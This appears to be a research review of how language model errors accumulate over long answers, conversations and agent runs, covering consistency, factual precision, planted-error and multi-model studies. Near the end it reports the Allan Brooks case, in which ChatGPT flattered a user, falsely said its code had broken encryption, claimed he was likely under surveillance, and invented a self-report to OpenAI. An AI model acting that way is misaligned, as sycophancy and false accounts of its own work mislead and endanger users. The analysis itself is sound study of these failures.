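In these stories, doubling the length only about doubled the number of contradictions. If every pair of statements were equally likely to conflict, it would have quadrupled them, because a story with 100 statements contains 4,950 pairs and one with 200 contains 19,900. One possible reason for the slower growth is that most new statements have little to do with most old ones. *ConWriter* (2026), which describes a system for keeping stories consistent, found that some models made fewer errors per word in stories four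 times as long. It cautions that this does not mean longer stories are easier, because the comparison covered few cases and a long coherent passage can dilute a few errors.

So contradictions accumulate as a story gets longer, but these results show no sign that they accumulate faster. They also tended to appear around the middle of a story rather than at the end.

Li and colleagues measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of two Qwen3 models' predictions at the points where the models contradicted themselves. It was 12% above the whole-text average in the larger model and 19% above in the smaller one. If the earlier detail had firmly settled the matter, one continuation would have had nearly all the probability and entropy would have been below average. A model's options can therefore narrow on average while some facts remain open enough for it to contradict them.

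### Local and global consistency

The snowballing experiment, which suggests that models stick to their claims, is compatible with the contradictions found in *Lost in Stories* because the two results concern different distances. In the snowballing experiment, the supporting claim comes within a sentence or two of the answer. In the stories, geographical contradictions came on average 31% of the story's length after the original fact, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. The average gap was similar for contradictions about dates and times but only 5% for confusions about who is narrating, so some errors do occur at close range.

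A text is locally consistent if each statement agrees with the statements shortly before it. It is globally consistent if all its statements can be true together. Using the notation for the world of a text, with a window of k earlier statements, the two conditions are

- **local consistency:** W(sᵢ₋ₖ) ∩ … ∩ W(sᵢ) is not empty, for any position i after the first k statements
- **global consistency:** W(s₁) ∩ W(s₂) ∩ … ∩ W(sₙ) is not empty

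A text can be locally consistent without being globally consistent. Suppose that in a biography, Edith Marlow is older than her sister Anne on page one, Anne is older than their sister Clara on page five, and Clara is older than Edith on page nine. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three can't. A checker that compares passages two at a time, like the one in *Lost in Stories*, could miss this kind of contradiction.

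A model needs only local consistency to build on a recent invention. To describe a whole world other than ours, it also needs global consistency, because a text that contradicts itself describes no single world. Suppose Marlow goes to school in Whitby on page two of the biography and retires to "her native Penzance" on page thirty. Both birthplaces are false, so the contradiction hasn't brought the text any closer to her real birthplace, Bristol. On Lewis's method for inconsistent stories, the biography divides into a Whitby fragment and a Penzance fragment, each describing a slightly different Marlow. A long text could consist of many such fragments, each developed for a page or two and then dropped.

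This patchwork is more plausible for weaker models than for the best ones. Even if GPT-5 made 1.6 times as many errors as the checker reported, it would make about one for every seven 9,000-word stories, so most of its stories would contain no error of the kinds the checker looks for. Better models are therefore more capable of maintaining a false world, if they start one. Software such as *ConWriter* can help them further by recording established details and checking new text against them, and an agent's saved notes can similarly preserve an invention.

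However, a model may keep to a character's birthplace in a novel more reliably than to a guessed birthplace in a biography. In a novel, the model is expected to invent and the character has no true birthplace, whereas in a biography, what the model learned in training can lead it back to the truth. Consistency also doesn't show that the model builds on its inventions. *Lost in Stories* counts conflicts with earlier details but not claims that follow from them, and the snowballing experiment finds such claims only within short answers.

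## Whether answers become less accurate as they get longer

If the drift thesis is right, claims near the end of a long answer should be false more often than claims near the beginning. Several research groups have found this pattern, but it has other possible causes. A model may begin with the facts it is most likely to get right, or it may become less accurate when the context is long, whether or not that context contains errors.

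### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A page about a botanist usually contains both true and false statements. To measure how much of it is true, researchers split it into short statements, often called atomic facts, that each contain one piece of information, and check each one against a source. The share found to be true is the text's factual precision. Language models usually split the text and check the statements, because a long answer can contain hundreds of claims.

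In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) split a short example text about the rapper Iggy Azalea into seven claims. The text gives her birth date as 7 June 1990, calls her a rapper and a singer, and then gives her birth year as 1989. Only the last claim counts as false, so the precision is 86%, although two of the six true claims are merely that she was born. In another example, one mistake, calling a mixtape an album, results in three false claims, so neighbouring false claims can come from a single error.

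The result also depends on the source used for checking. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares three checking methods, including the paper's own method, BAFE, with the majority verdict of three people on 786 claims from biographies.

| Method | Source for checking | Agreement with people | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70% | 40 seconds |
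| SAFE | Five Google searches per claim | 84% | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | A Wikipedia page, then one Google search if the page doesn't support the claim | 89% | 7 minutes |

FActScore marks a true claim as unsupported if it isn't on the subject's page. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty might mention that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, which appears on the film's page but not on Flaherty's. Splitting the biography into separate claims can also produce "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing which film.

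All three methods treat a claim as false if they find no support for it. This can make longer answers seem less accurate than they are, because later claims tend to be more obscure. If a biography of Edith Marlow correctly names the ship that took her to Madeira, but only a paper archive records it, the claim will still lower the score. Precision also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out, and it gives every claim the same weight, so a made-up detail about a jackdaw lowers the score as much as a wrong birthplace.

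The most important limitation of precision as a test of the drift thesis is that it scores each claim separately. A biography with ten unrelated mistakes gets the same score as one with ten mistakes that all follow from the false detail "Whitby". Precision can therefore show that a text becomes less accurate, but not that it has begun to describe a fictional world.

### Biographies that start well

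Spataru and colleagues had LLaMA2, with 70 billion parameters, write Wikipedia-style biographies of 500 people and used an adapted version of FActScore to label each claim. They use "semantic drift" for any growing loss of relevance, coherence or truth, which is broader than the drift thesis. Their semantic drift score looks for the point that best divides a text into a true beginning and a false remainder:

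SD = max over k of ½ × (share of the first k claims that are true + share of the remaining claims that are false)

In the worked example, the best split comes after the eighth claim. Up to that point, 88% of the claims are true, and after it, 78% are false, which gives a score of 0.83. A text with all its true claims before its false ones would score 1. The LLaMA2 and GPT-4 biographies both averaged 0.78, even though GPT-4 got more claims right.

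Spataru and colleagues expected a text without a clear order to score about 0.5, but choosing the best split raises the score. About 45% of the claims in the LLaMA2 biographies were true. Suppose a biography opens with one true claim, such as the person's nationality, and 55% of the remaining claims are false, in no particular order. If the split can come after the first claim, the score is already ½ × (1 + 0.55) = 0.775, close to the average they found.

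A shuffling test provides better evidence. For the roughly 40% of biographies that scored 0.75 or more, the true and false labels were shuffled 1,000 times. On average, fewer than 2% of the shuffles scored as high as the original order. The pattern is therefore real in a large minority of the biographies, but the test doesn't establish it for the rest.

The decline usually began early. In 37% of the biographies, the best split fell within the first tenth of the claims, and fewer than 7% had ten true claims before the first false one. Many were accurate only briefly, and some then repeated themselves. A biography of Queen Suthida of Thailand called her a former actress, model, beauty queen and Miss Universe in successive sentences. Others fit the drift thesis better. One correctly called Steve Cummins a professional rugby player, then falsely said he had played for four well-known clubs. A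 biography of the actor Matthew Perry was mostly accurate until it said he attended the University of Southern California, where he had only intended to study.

If the false claims come late, ending the text sooner should help. Spataru and colleagues tried several ways to do this. In one, they stopped the model when the end-of-text token was among its five most likely next tokens. In another, they generated three more versions of the biography and stopped when a sentence matched them much less well than the opening sentence did. They also tried generating five candidates for each sentence and keeping the one that best matched the other versions. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

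| Method | Claims per biography | Factual precision | True claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 44 | 45% | 20 |
| Stop at the best split | 10 | 82% | 8 |
| Stop when the end token is likely | 14 | 58% | 8 |
| Stop when versions disagree | 13 | 68% | 9 |
| Pick the best of five sentences | 40 | 53% | 21 |
| Pick the best of five and stop when versions disagree | 17 | 67% | 12 |
| Ask another system one question | 42 | 44% | 19 |
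| Ask as many questions as wanted | 19 | 54% | 11 |

Stopping at the best split shows how much stopping could achieve, but it isn't practical because it requires knowing which claims are true. Each of the three stopping rules in the table discards more than half of the true claims when used alone. Picking the best of five sentences keeps the true claims and removes about five false ones, so the model could often have written a more accurate sentence than the one it first sampled.

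In the last two rows, LLaMA2 could send questions to a system that looked up answers, but this did little to bring its text back to the truth. LLaMA2 had seen just one example of how to ask, asked many unnecessary questions and coped badly with wrong answers. It sometimes went on to write made-up paragraphs about the lookup system itself. Because LLaMA2 used the system so poorly, this result provides little evidence about current models that developers have trained to search.

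### Three possible causes

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, and changed only the requested length. The factual precision of the biographies fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, precision fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

These averages don't show where in the text accuracy declines. If the longer biographies start out as accurate as the shorter ones and claims are evenly spread, the second hundred words have a precision of about 2 × 92.2 − 94.5 = 89.9%, and the next three hundred average (5 × 90.5 − 2 × 92.2)/3 = 89.4%. On this rough estimate, accuracy falls after the first hundred words and then stays nearly level, whereas we would expect it to keep falling if the drift thesis were true.

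Zhao and colleagues considered three explanations. In error propagation, early errors cause later ones. In the long-context explanation, the amount of preceding text makes errors more likely, even if all of it is true. In facts exhaustion, the model uses up its most reliable knowledge and has to continue with less reliable knowledge.

#### Error propagation

They first looked at whether false claims occur near one another. If xₜ is 1 when claim t is false and 0 when it is true, and x̄ is the average for the text, the autocorrelation at a distance of k claims is

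rₖ = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

A value of 0 means that knowing a claim is false doesn't help predict whether the claim k places later is false. GPT-4o's biographies had a value of about 0.1 for adjacent claims and close to 0 beyond that. In the two-state chain described earlier, the value for adjacent claims equals 1 − e − r. With about 9.5% of claims false, this gives a recovery probability r of about 0.8, so the claim after a false one was usually true. The 0.1 may overstate how much errors propagate, because splitting one mistake into several false claims also raises the value.

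However, this calculation compares each claim with the average for its own text, so it would miss an early error that made everything after it slightly less accurate. Zhao and colleagues therefore also planted errors. They wrote a version of each biography's first sentence with false details, then had GPT-4o continue from both the original and the false version. In one case, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943.

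| Opening | Precision of first sentence | Precision of second sentence | Precision of everything after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| With planted errors | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The errors hardly affected the second sentence, and the rest was no less accurate than before. This is strong evidence that one false statement doesn't usually make the rest of a GPT-4o biography less accurate. But few other facts about an actor depend on whether he was born in 1942 or 1943, so the result may not hold for errors that more facts depend on.

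The later claims could also differ even when precision is equal. A planted error could change which false claims follow without changing how many there are, as the guessed birthplace changed the claim about Marlow's school.

#### Long context

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of length by asking for biographies in two sections. The first covered the person's early life or personal life and varied from 100 to 500 words. They scored only the second, which was always 200 words about the person's career. When the first section covered early life, the career section's precision was 92.5% after a short first section and 92.3% after one of about 400 words. When the first section covered personal life, precision rose from 92.5% to 92.8%.

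This result is also evidence against error propagation. When GPT-4o wrote 400 words about early life or personal life alone, about one claim in six was false. The longer first sections must therefore have added more false claims to the context, yet GPT-4o wrote about the career just as accurately.

#### Exhaustion of reliable facts

The remaining test held total length constant. GPT-4o wrote either 400 words on one topic, such as early life, or 200 words on each of two topics. Zhao and colleagues combined the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics equally. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% with one topic per answer and 88.3% with two. For early life and personal life, it was 82.5% with one and 85.4% with two. They conclude that exhaustion is the main cause of the decline.

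Exhaustion fits the results best, although the test doesn't fully isolate it. Changing the subject also limits how far a model can develop an invention. If it has made up a school for Marlow, it can add teachers, prizes and school friends over 400 words on her childhood, but it has less space to do so if it moves on to her career after 200. Both explanations predict more accurate answers with two topics.

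One of Zhao and colleagues' examples shows inconsistency rather than a model running out of facts. GPT-4o's 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly dates his promotion to chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court to 2009, which they present as the kind of unreliable detail that longer answers add. But the 100-word version had already dated the start of his term to February 2010.

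All these experiments used GPT-4o, which is now more than two years old. No biography was much longer than a page, so the results don't rule out drift that begins later in longer texts.

### Falling accuracy without a fictional world

Running out of well-known facts is enough to make a text less accurate as it gets longer, even if every claim is independent of the others. As an invented example, suppose a model can make sixty claims about Marlow and starts with the best-known facts, as most human biographers do.

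| Claims added | Chance that each is true | Precision of the whole text so far |
|---|---|---|
| First 20 | 98% | 98% |
| Next 20 | 90% | 94% |
| Last 20 | 70% | 86% |

The false share rises from 2% to 30%, as the drift thesis predicts, but the dependent share is zero because no claim builds on an earlier invention. The text becomes less accurate, but its errors don't form a connected story. For example, the biography might name the wrong publisher, overstate the number of ferns Marlow collected and get the month of her death wrong. Correcting the publisher would not fix the other two mistakes.

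Running out of well-known facts also explains why stopping early improves accuracy. Stopping early removes the claims the model knows least about, which would help even if earlier errors never caused later ones. Researchers could test this explanation by having the model start with obscure facts and finish with well-known ones. If the explanation is right, accuracy should rise towards the end of the answer.

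Running out of remembered facts can't be the only reason for late errors, because models also make them when they have all the facts in front of them. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had four models summarise documents of up to 8,000 tokens at up to 30% of the original length. They measured faithfulness, or how well the document supports each claim. On the longest Wikipedia articles, the faithfulness of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 0.76 in the first fifth of its summaries to 0.61 in the last. In summaries written by people, faithfulness dipped in the middle but recovered by the end.

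In the last sentence of its summary, the Llama model gave about four times as much attention (the weight a model gives to each earlier token) to the summary itself as it did in the first and middle sentences. A Mistral model whose accuracy did not consistently fall did not show this shift. This is only a correlation in a few small models, but it fits a version of the drift thesis in which a model relies more and more on its own words. When Yang and colleagues had a model summarise a document in pieces and then merge the results, the gap between the last fifth and the rest shrank from 10 points to 2.

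Some of the late errors may come from the scoring. The checker compared each claim with one part of the document at a time, so a closing sentence that sums up several parts may match none of them well. But models that describe pictures show a similar pattern. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) found that these models mention objects missing from the picture more often later in a description, and it suggests that the context, beyond length alone, may be a cause.

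### Planting and correcting errors in 2026

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tests 55 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks with exactly one correct answer, which avoids the problems of claim-by-claim checking. The tasks in its benchmark, SALT, include multiplying matrices, predicting the output of a computer program and listing all the words of a certain kind in a passage. Software can mark each item in an answer as right or wrong without another model's judgement.

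Across these tasks, the models were more accurate early in their answers than later. Past errors also predicted future ones. When 15% of the preceding items were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time. This doesn't show that the earlier errors caused the later ones, since a weak model working on a hard problem will make many errors throughout.

To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, Amit and colleagues had a model replace each letter in a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G, and vice versa). The researchers took the model's partial answer and either corrected some of its wrong letters or replaced some of its right letters with random wrong ones. The model then generated the next letter again. The correct next letter depends only on the original sequence, so these changes did not affect it.

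The table shows how much the chance of a correct next letter changed on average, in percentage points. The adjusted rows give the estimated effect of each kind of change after accounting for the other.

| Letters counted | After corrections | After planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer so far | +11.7 | −23.1 |
| Whole answer so far, adjusted | +8.3 | −21.4 |
| Last ten letters | +6.3 | −23.8 |
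| Last ten letters, adjusted | +2.5 | −16.4 |

Planted errors reduced accuracy between two and nearly seven times as much as corrections improved it. Errors anywhere in the answer mattered. When the analysis accounted for both, the correctness of the whole answer had about twice the effect of the correctness of the last ten letters. Planting and correcting errors weren't exact opposites, though, because the planted errors were random letters while the corrected ones were the model's own mistakes, which may follow a pattern that is easier to continue from.

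Accuracy also fell with length. In the fitted model, when the answer so far is entirely correct, the estimated chance of getting the next letter right falls from 92% at the start to 23% at the greatest length tested, which is about the same as guessing among four letters. Most of the overall drop occurred within the first 67 letters. Amit and colleagues treat length as the lesser influence because its effect levels off, but the effect is not small. They did not assign lengths at random, so this result is weaker evidence of causation than the result from planted errors.

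### How far the results conflict

Zhao and colleagues found that planted errors did almost no lasting harm, while Amit and colleagues found that they did a lot. One difference is how much of the answer the errors made up. Zhao and colleagues altered only the opening sentence, making about one in seven of its claims false, and about sixty more claims followed. In Amit and colleagues' DNA task, the planted errors could make up a large part of the answer.

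The earlier text also has a different role in the two tasks. A DNA answer is a long series of examples of one rule. If many of them pair A with G, they are evidence for a different rule, even though the prompt states the right one. Getting an actor's birth date wrong gives the model no comparable reason to get the actor's films wrong. The running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, in which a history of errors made the next addition less accurate, resembles the DNA task in this respect.

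A model copying a sequence also has to keep track of its place in the original, which could be harder after wrong letters or in a long answer. This might explain why length hardly affected the career sections but mattered so much here and in the LongProc tests, where accuracy fell even when the preceding output was correct. But losing its place can't fully explain the effect of the planted errors, because recent letters should then have mattered most, and they didn't.

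So differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement, but nobody has confirmed this by running both experiments on the same models. Neither result shows what happens when a third of a biography is false. A model might treat the false claims as a sign that it is continuing an unreliable text and make more errors, or it might keep recalling each new fact correctly. The DNA experiment makes the first possibility more plausible but doesn't establish it. It also can't show a model developing a fictional world, because a wrong DNA letter has no consequences that the model could develop into a story.

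### Asking for the same fact elsewhere

The most direct way to separate the three causes is to take a claim from late in an answer and ask about it under different conditions. If a biography gets Marlow's school wrong on page four, the experimenter could ask about the school in a new conversation, after four pages of true text about her, and after the same pages with a false birthplace.

| Cause of the error | Asked alone | After true pages | After pages with the false birthplace |
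|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Long context | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Error propagation | Right | Right | Wrong |

Real results would be percentages across many facts, since a model may also be right by chance or fail for several reasons at once. The true pages must not give away the answer. The experimenter would also have to record which wrong school the model names, because inventions can affect later claims without lowering accuracy. If "Whitby" leads to a school in Whitby and "Penzance" to one in Penzance, the model's later claims depend on its inventions, even if it would have got the answer wrong anyway.

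*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 3,000 factual questions about 600 topics. Each model answered every question both separately and in a request that combined five questions on one topic. All but the two smallest models were more accurate when they answered the questions separately. When the two formats gave different results, the model was usually right on the separate question and wrong in the longer answer. Running out of known facts can't explain those errors, because the model had answered the same questions correctly when asked separately.

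In the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51% for the first question to 30% for the fifth. It was also higher after a run of correct answers and lower after a run of wrong ones. After three wrong answers in a row, only 24% of the next answers were right. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues regard this pattern as a form of hallucination snowballing, the tendency to back up one false claim with another. But half of their topics came from Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half from its least viewed, so three wrong answers suggest that the topic is obscure and that the fourth answer would probably be wrong anyway.

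Harder questions could also explain the fall from 51% to 30%. A language model wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles and may have put the easier ones first. Comparing accuracy on the first and fifth questions when each is asked alone would show how much of the fall comes from their difficulty. Correcting a model's first four answers before it answers the fifth question would then show how much its own mistakes contribute.

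## What happens in long conversations and long agent runs

Most of the answers in the previous section were no longer than a page or two, and nobody interrupted the model while it wrote. Conversations and agent runs can extend to thousands of messages. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, usually with tools and saved notes. Other people, programs or models add to these texts as they grow, so the fifth premise of the drift argument, that nothing outside the text corrects it, may no longer hold. But outside input can also make drift worse, because a user can accept something the model made up and add to it.

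### Models that talk only to one another

The strictest test of the premise is a conversation written entirely by models. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of the same model talk for up to 1,000 rounds with no topic, task or reward. Each copy could use only the recent conversation and a memory that retrieved older parts of it. The main experiment ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, three times each.

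To measure how far a conversation moved from its starting point, Kong and colleagues divided it into blocks of ten rounds. They converted the text of each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If e₁ is the embedding of the first block and eₜ that of block t, the distance between them is

d = 1 − cos(eₜ, e₁)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. Blocks with nearly the same meaning have a distance near 0, and blocks with unrelated meanings have a distance closer to 1.

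Over the last 500 rounds, the average distance from the first block was only 0.19. The conversations moved away from their openings early on, then stayed at about the same distance even though the models kept introducing new words. Kong and colleagues call this semantic collapse. Separate runs of the same model also stayed fairly similar to one another. When models continued six open-ended Reddit discussions, the human discussions moved 0.14 further on average than the models' continuations of the same length.

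An expanding fiction would instead keep adding people and events that the opening did not mention. For example, three models talking about Edith Marlow might invent a brother, then the brother's shipping company, then a lawsuit against the company, then the judge's daughter. A conversation that only restates itself in new words adds no such details, so the set of possible worlds it describes stays the same. In all four models that Kong and colleagues examined for changes of style, the conversation also shifted from making statements towards asking questions, which assert nothing.

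However, the distance measures meaning, not truth. A conversation that stayed on Marlow's childhood in Whitby for 1,000 rounds could add hundreds of false details about her school and neighbours without moving far from its opening. The models' conversations also had no topic, so there were few facts to get wrong. The convergence is therefore good evidence that fictions don't keep spreading to new subjects, but weak evidence that they don't grow within a single subject.

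Kong and colleagues tried thirteen kinds of intervention to keep the conversations moving. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 made the vocabulary of Phi-4, a Microsoft model, about 36 times as large but cut its average distance from the opening from 0.15 to 0.02. Neither mixing models from different companies nor adding more models reliably helped. Training a model to produce more varied text made separate runs less alike, but only because each run ended up repeating its own nonsense.

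They also interrupted some conversations with random material every 30 rounds. The meaning of these conversations fluctuated, but they did not become more wide-ranging. This matters for the fifth premise because random material comes from outside the conversation but has no bearing on whether any claim in it is true, so it interrupts the model without correcting it.

A single model that read only its own output also levelled off, so the effect doesn't require a conversation. To look for a cause, Kong and colleagues replayed transcripts through a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Some parts of the network find an earlier passage similar to the current one and promote the token that came next. That token was the model's top prediction 61% of the time, and this retrieval grew modestly stronger as the conversation went on. If this mechanism explains the convergence, the models were relying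 on their own earlier text, which fits the drift thesis, but they repeated it instead of making new claims.

### Debates, books and research

Text from somebody else can correct a model or mislead it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions, gave them a task, and then asked the same questions again.

In one set of tests, two models debated a question, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 potentially unsafe requests that one model had accepted and another had refused. In the other set, the model read up to 80,000 words of political writing or used a search agent to research political and historical figures, without anyone trying to persuade it. It then answered 51 survey questions on issues such as gun control. The table shows the share of stated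 positions that changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with information | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% | 73% | 14% | 2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25% | 27% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24% | 24% | 7% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | 38% | 12% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13% | 10% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27% | 11% |

These changes are large, especially in GPT-5, and the models' actions changed too. When Geng and colleagues gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool or action implied a position, GPT-5's choices changed in 41% of cases after a debate and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 40%.

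But the "beliefs" in the title are opinions. The questions were about moral, safety and political positions, and none had a checkable answer such as a date or a birthplace. A model that comes to favour a ban on single-use plastics has not drifted into a fictional world, and changing position in response to a good argument can be reasonable. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that text in the context can change a model's later answers even when nobody intends it to.

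More text produced more change only in some cases. When one model tried to persuade another, the other's stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds and then stabilised, while its choices of action kept changing. When models read conservative material, more of their positions changed as the reading grew from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. With progressive material, any change usually came early.

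Geng and colleagues also tried to find out which sentences caused the shift by hiding those most closely related to each survey question and giving the model the rest. This did not consistently reduce the shift. In a small test with conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed 90% of its positions after they hid the 200 most relevant sentences. They conclude that the overall framing of the material mattered more than specific information. If invented facts work the same way, deleting the sentence that says Marlow was born in Whitby would not be enough, because the sea captains and the Yorkshire dialect would still suggest it.

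Doing research changed stated positions less than reading did, probably because the search agent kept only short excerpts and summaries of what it found. The effect of context on an agent may therefore depend on how its developers designed its note-taking.

### Sixteen rounds of misleading context

Factual questions would test the premise more directly. In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions. They asked each question 16 times, first alone and then with a growing collection of snippets written by GPT-4o. One series of snippets mixed relevant, mostly accurate statements with subtly false ones, and the other contained distracting material.

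In the relevant series, Wei and colleagues classed 78% to 90% of answers as hallucinations after the first snippet and 90% to 92% by the last round. In the distracting series, they classed 88% to 96% as hallucinations after the first snippet and 100% by the last round. They conclude that hallucinations increase with added context and then solidify, after which ordinary corrections in the conversation no longer work.

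The evidence for this is weak. An answer counted as a hallucination if it failed any one of three checks, and one check flagged every name or number that did not appear in the reference answers. A correct answer could fail for adding a true detail, which may be why the rates were so high from the start. The results also seem to contain a mistake. In every reported round from the seventh on, all six models have the same score for similarity to the reference answers, to four decimal places, and two rows of figures for a Llama model repeat those for a Qwen model.

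The claim about correction is also indirect, because Wei and colleagues describe no test in which anyone corrected a model. They measure how much the model's attention differs from its attention to the original question, and infer that errors have solidified because this measure levels off at about 0.69. But the measure cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.693. Since it compares a short prompt with an ever longer one, it would tend to approach that limit whatever the added text contained.

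### A false discovery that grew for three weeks

On 6 May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Over the next three weeks, he came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the internet's security. According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, the conversation took about 300 hours. Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

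It began when Brooks casually remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT praised the remark as insightful. Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine* that 36 messages after the question about pi, ChatGPT told Brooks he was articulating what some of the most advanced thinkers were only beginning to whisper. Brooks and ChatGPT developed the idea that numbers change over time into a theory that ChatGPT named "chronoarithmics".

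ChatGPT then said that the theory had cracked the encryption that protects payments and private messages. If that was true, the world's computer security was in danger and Brooks had to warn the authorities, so he sent them warnings that ChatGPT drafted. The authorities might then have started watching him, and ChatGPT told him that a national security agency was now probably doing so. It later claimed to have used the theory to decode a radio signal from space.

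The encryption claim has the same role in this story as "Whitby" has in Marlow's biography. Without it, there would be nothing to warn anyone about and no reason for anybody to watch Brooks. So ChatGPT kept an invention and built on it for days, as the drift thesis predicts, rather than merely accumulating unrelated mistakes.

The cause is less clear in this case. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, compares chatbots to improvising actors, who use what has already happened in a scene to decide what to add. That is close to the drift argument. But she also noticed sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them, which training on people's ratings of answers can reinforce. A sycophantic model might have kept the story going because Brooks enjoyed it, whether or not it treated its own earlier claims as settled. Both explanations predict the same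 replies for as long as Brooks believed the story.

Brooks did not simply believe everything, however. He looked for outside confirmation again and again.

| What Brooks tried or encountered | What happened |
|---|---|
| He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times for a reality check | ChatGPT reassured him every time |
| He sent screenshots to friends | They were enthusiastic, and some got drawn in |
| ChatGPT wrote real programs to break encryption, with little success | ChatGPT claimed that it had succeeded |
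| Nearly all the security experts and agencies he contacted ignored him | ChatGPT told him they were silent because the findings were so serious |
| His brother thought he was having delusions | ChatGPT sympathised and offered to write a simpler version of the story for the brother |
| He told Google's chatbot Gemini about the theory | Gemini replied that if it were viable, he would be a modern-day Einstein |
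| He asked Gemini again, in neutral terms | Gemini put the chance that the discovery was real at close to 0% |

Until the last row, outside events did not correct the story, and several became part of it. The clearest example is the experts' silence. Someone who had not accepted the premise would have taken it as mild evidence that the messages weren't worth answering, but within the story it became evidence of danger. Contrary evidence is unusually easy to fit into a story about secret discoveries. A parish register that records Marlow's baptism in Bristol, by contrast, is hard to interpret as support for the false claim that Marlow was born in Whitby.

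On 13 May, Brooks asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-playing loop and whether the discovery existed only within their conversation. ChatGPT replied that it wasn't role-playing and that he was on to something real. He was right to ask, but by then ChatGPT's context included a week of messages about the discovery.

### What ended the story

According to WAER (2026), an American public radio station, Brooks began to doubt the discovery when none of the experts responded. On 24 May, he opened a new chat with Gemini and described the discovery as a hypothetical case. Gemini replied that it was almost certainly false and that the other chatbot was probably playing along with the narrative. Brooks took these objections to ChatGPT, which defended the discovery. He then passed messages between the two chatbots for about half an hour, until ChatGPT conceded that none of it was real.

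When Brooks challenged the story during that half hour, ChatGPT at first defended its earlier claims. Sycophancy alone might have led it to concede at once, so its defense suggests that the accumulated text had some influence too, by keeping its answers consistent. But Brooks had already challenged it dozens of times and welcomed the reassurance, so ChatGPT may also have been giving him the kind of answer he had previously accepted.

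ChatGPT then agreed with him completely and apologised at length. This was a recovery, because its claims about the mathematics became true again. But it may have agreed without examining the mathematics, since it had received Gemini's objections and Brooks now also wanted it to agree with them. Its reliability may not have returned either. It told Brooks that it had reported itself to OpenAI and that a person was reviewing the case. This was probably another invention, as the first replies to Brooks's own complaint were automatic.

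The *New York Times* journalists ran a small experiment to see whether other chatbots would have behaved better. They gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts from the conversation and asked them to write the next reply. Wherever they entered the conversation, both models responded much as ChatGPT had. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

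A Gemini model continued the story when it joined partway through, but Gemini rejected the story when Brooks described it from the beginning in a new chat. The hallucination snowballing experiment found a similar contrast. The journalists' test also suggests that length was not the main problem, because they supplied fewer than 20 messages each time and that was enough to get the other models to continue the story. However, they ran only a few trials on a single transcript, and may not have tested the same versions of the models that Brooks used.

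Starting a new chat was not enough on its own either. Brooks's first check with Gemini was outside the ChatGPT conversation, but it didn't help him, and he later realised that his wording had been leading. Gemini's remark about Einstein was conditional on the theory being viable, so it confirmed nothing, but it gave a hopeful reader little reason to stop. The successful check used both a new chat and a question that allowed for the answer "no".

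Starting a new chat in ChatGPT might have worked less well, because OpenAI had recently introduced a memory feature that carried information from earlier chats into new ones. Toner points out that a new chat with this feature is not really a fresh start.

### Chat logs from nineteen users

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from using chatbots. Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved discussions of whether the chatbot was sentient. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, and about 12% with GPT-5.

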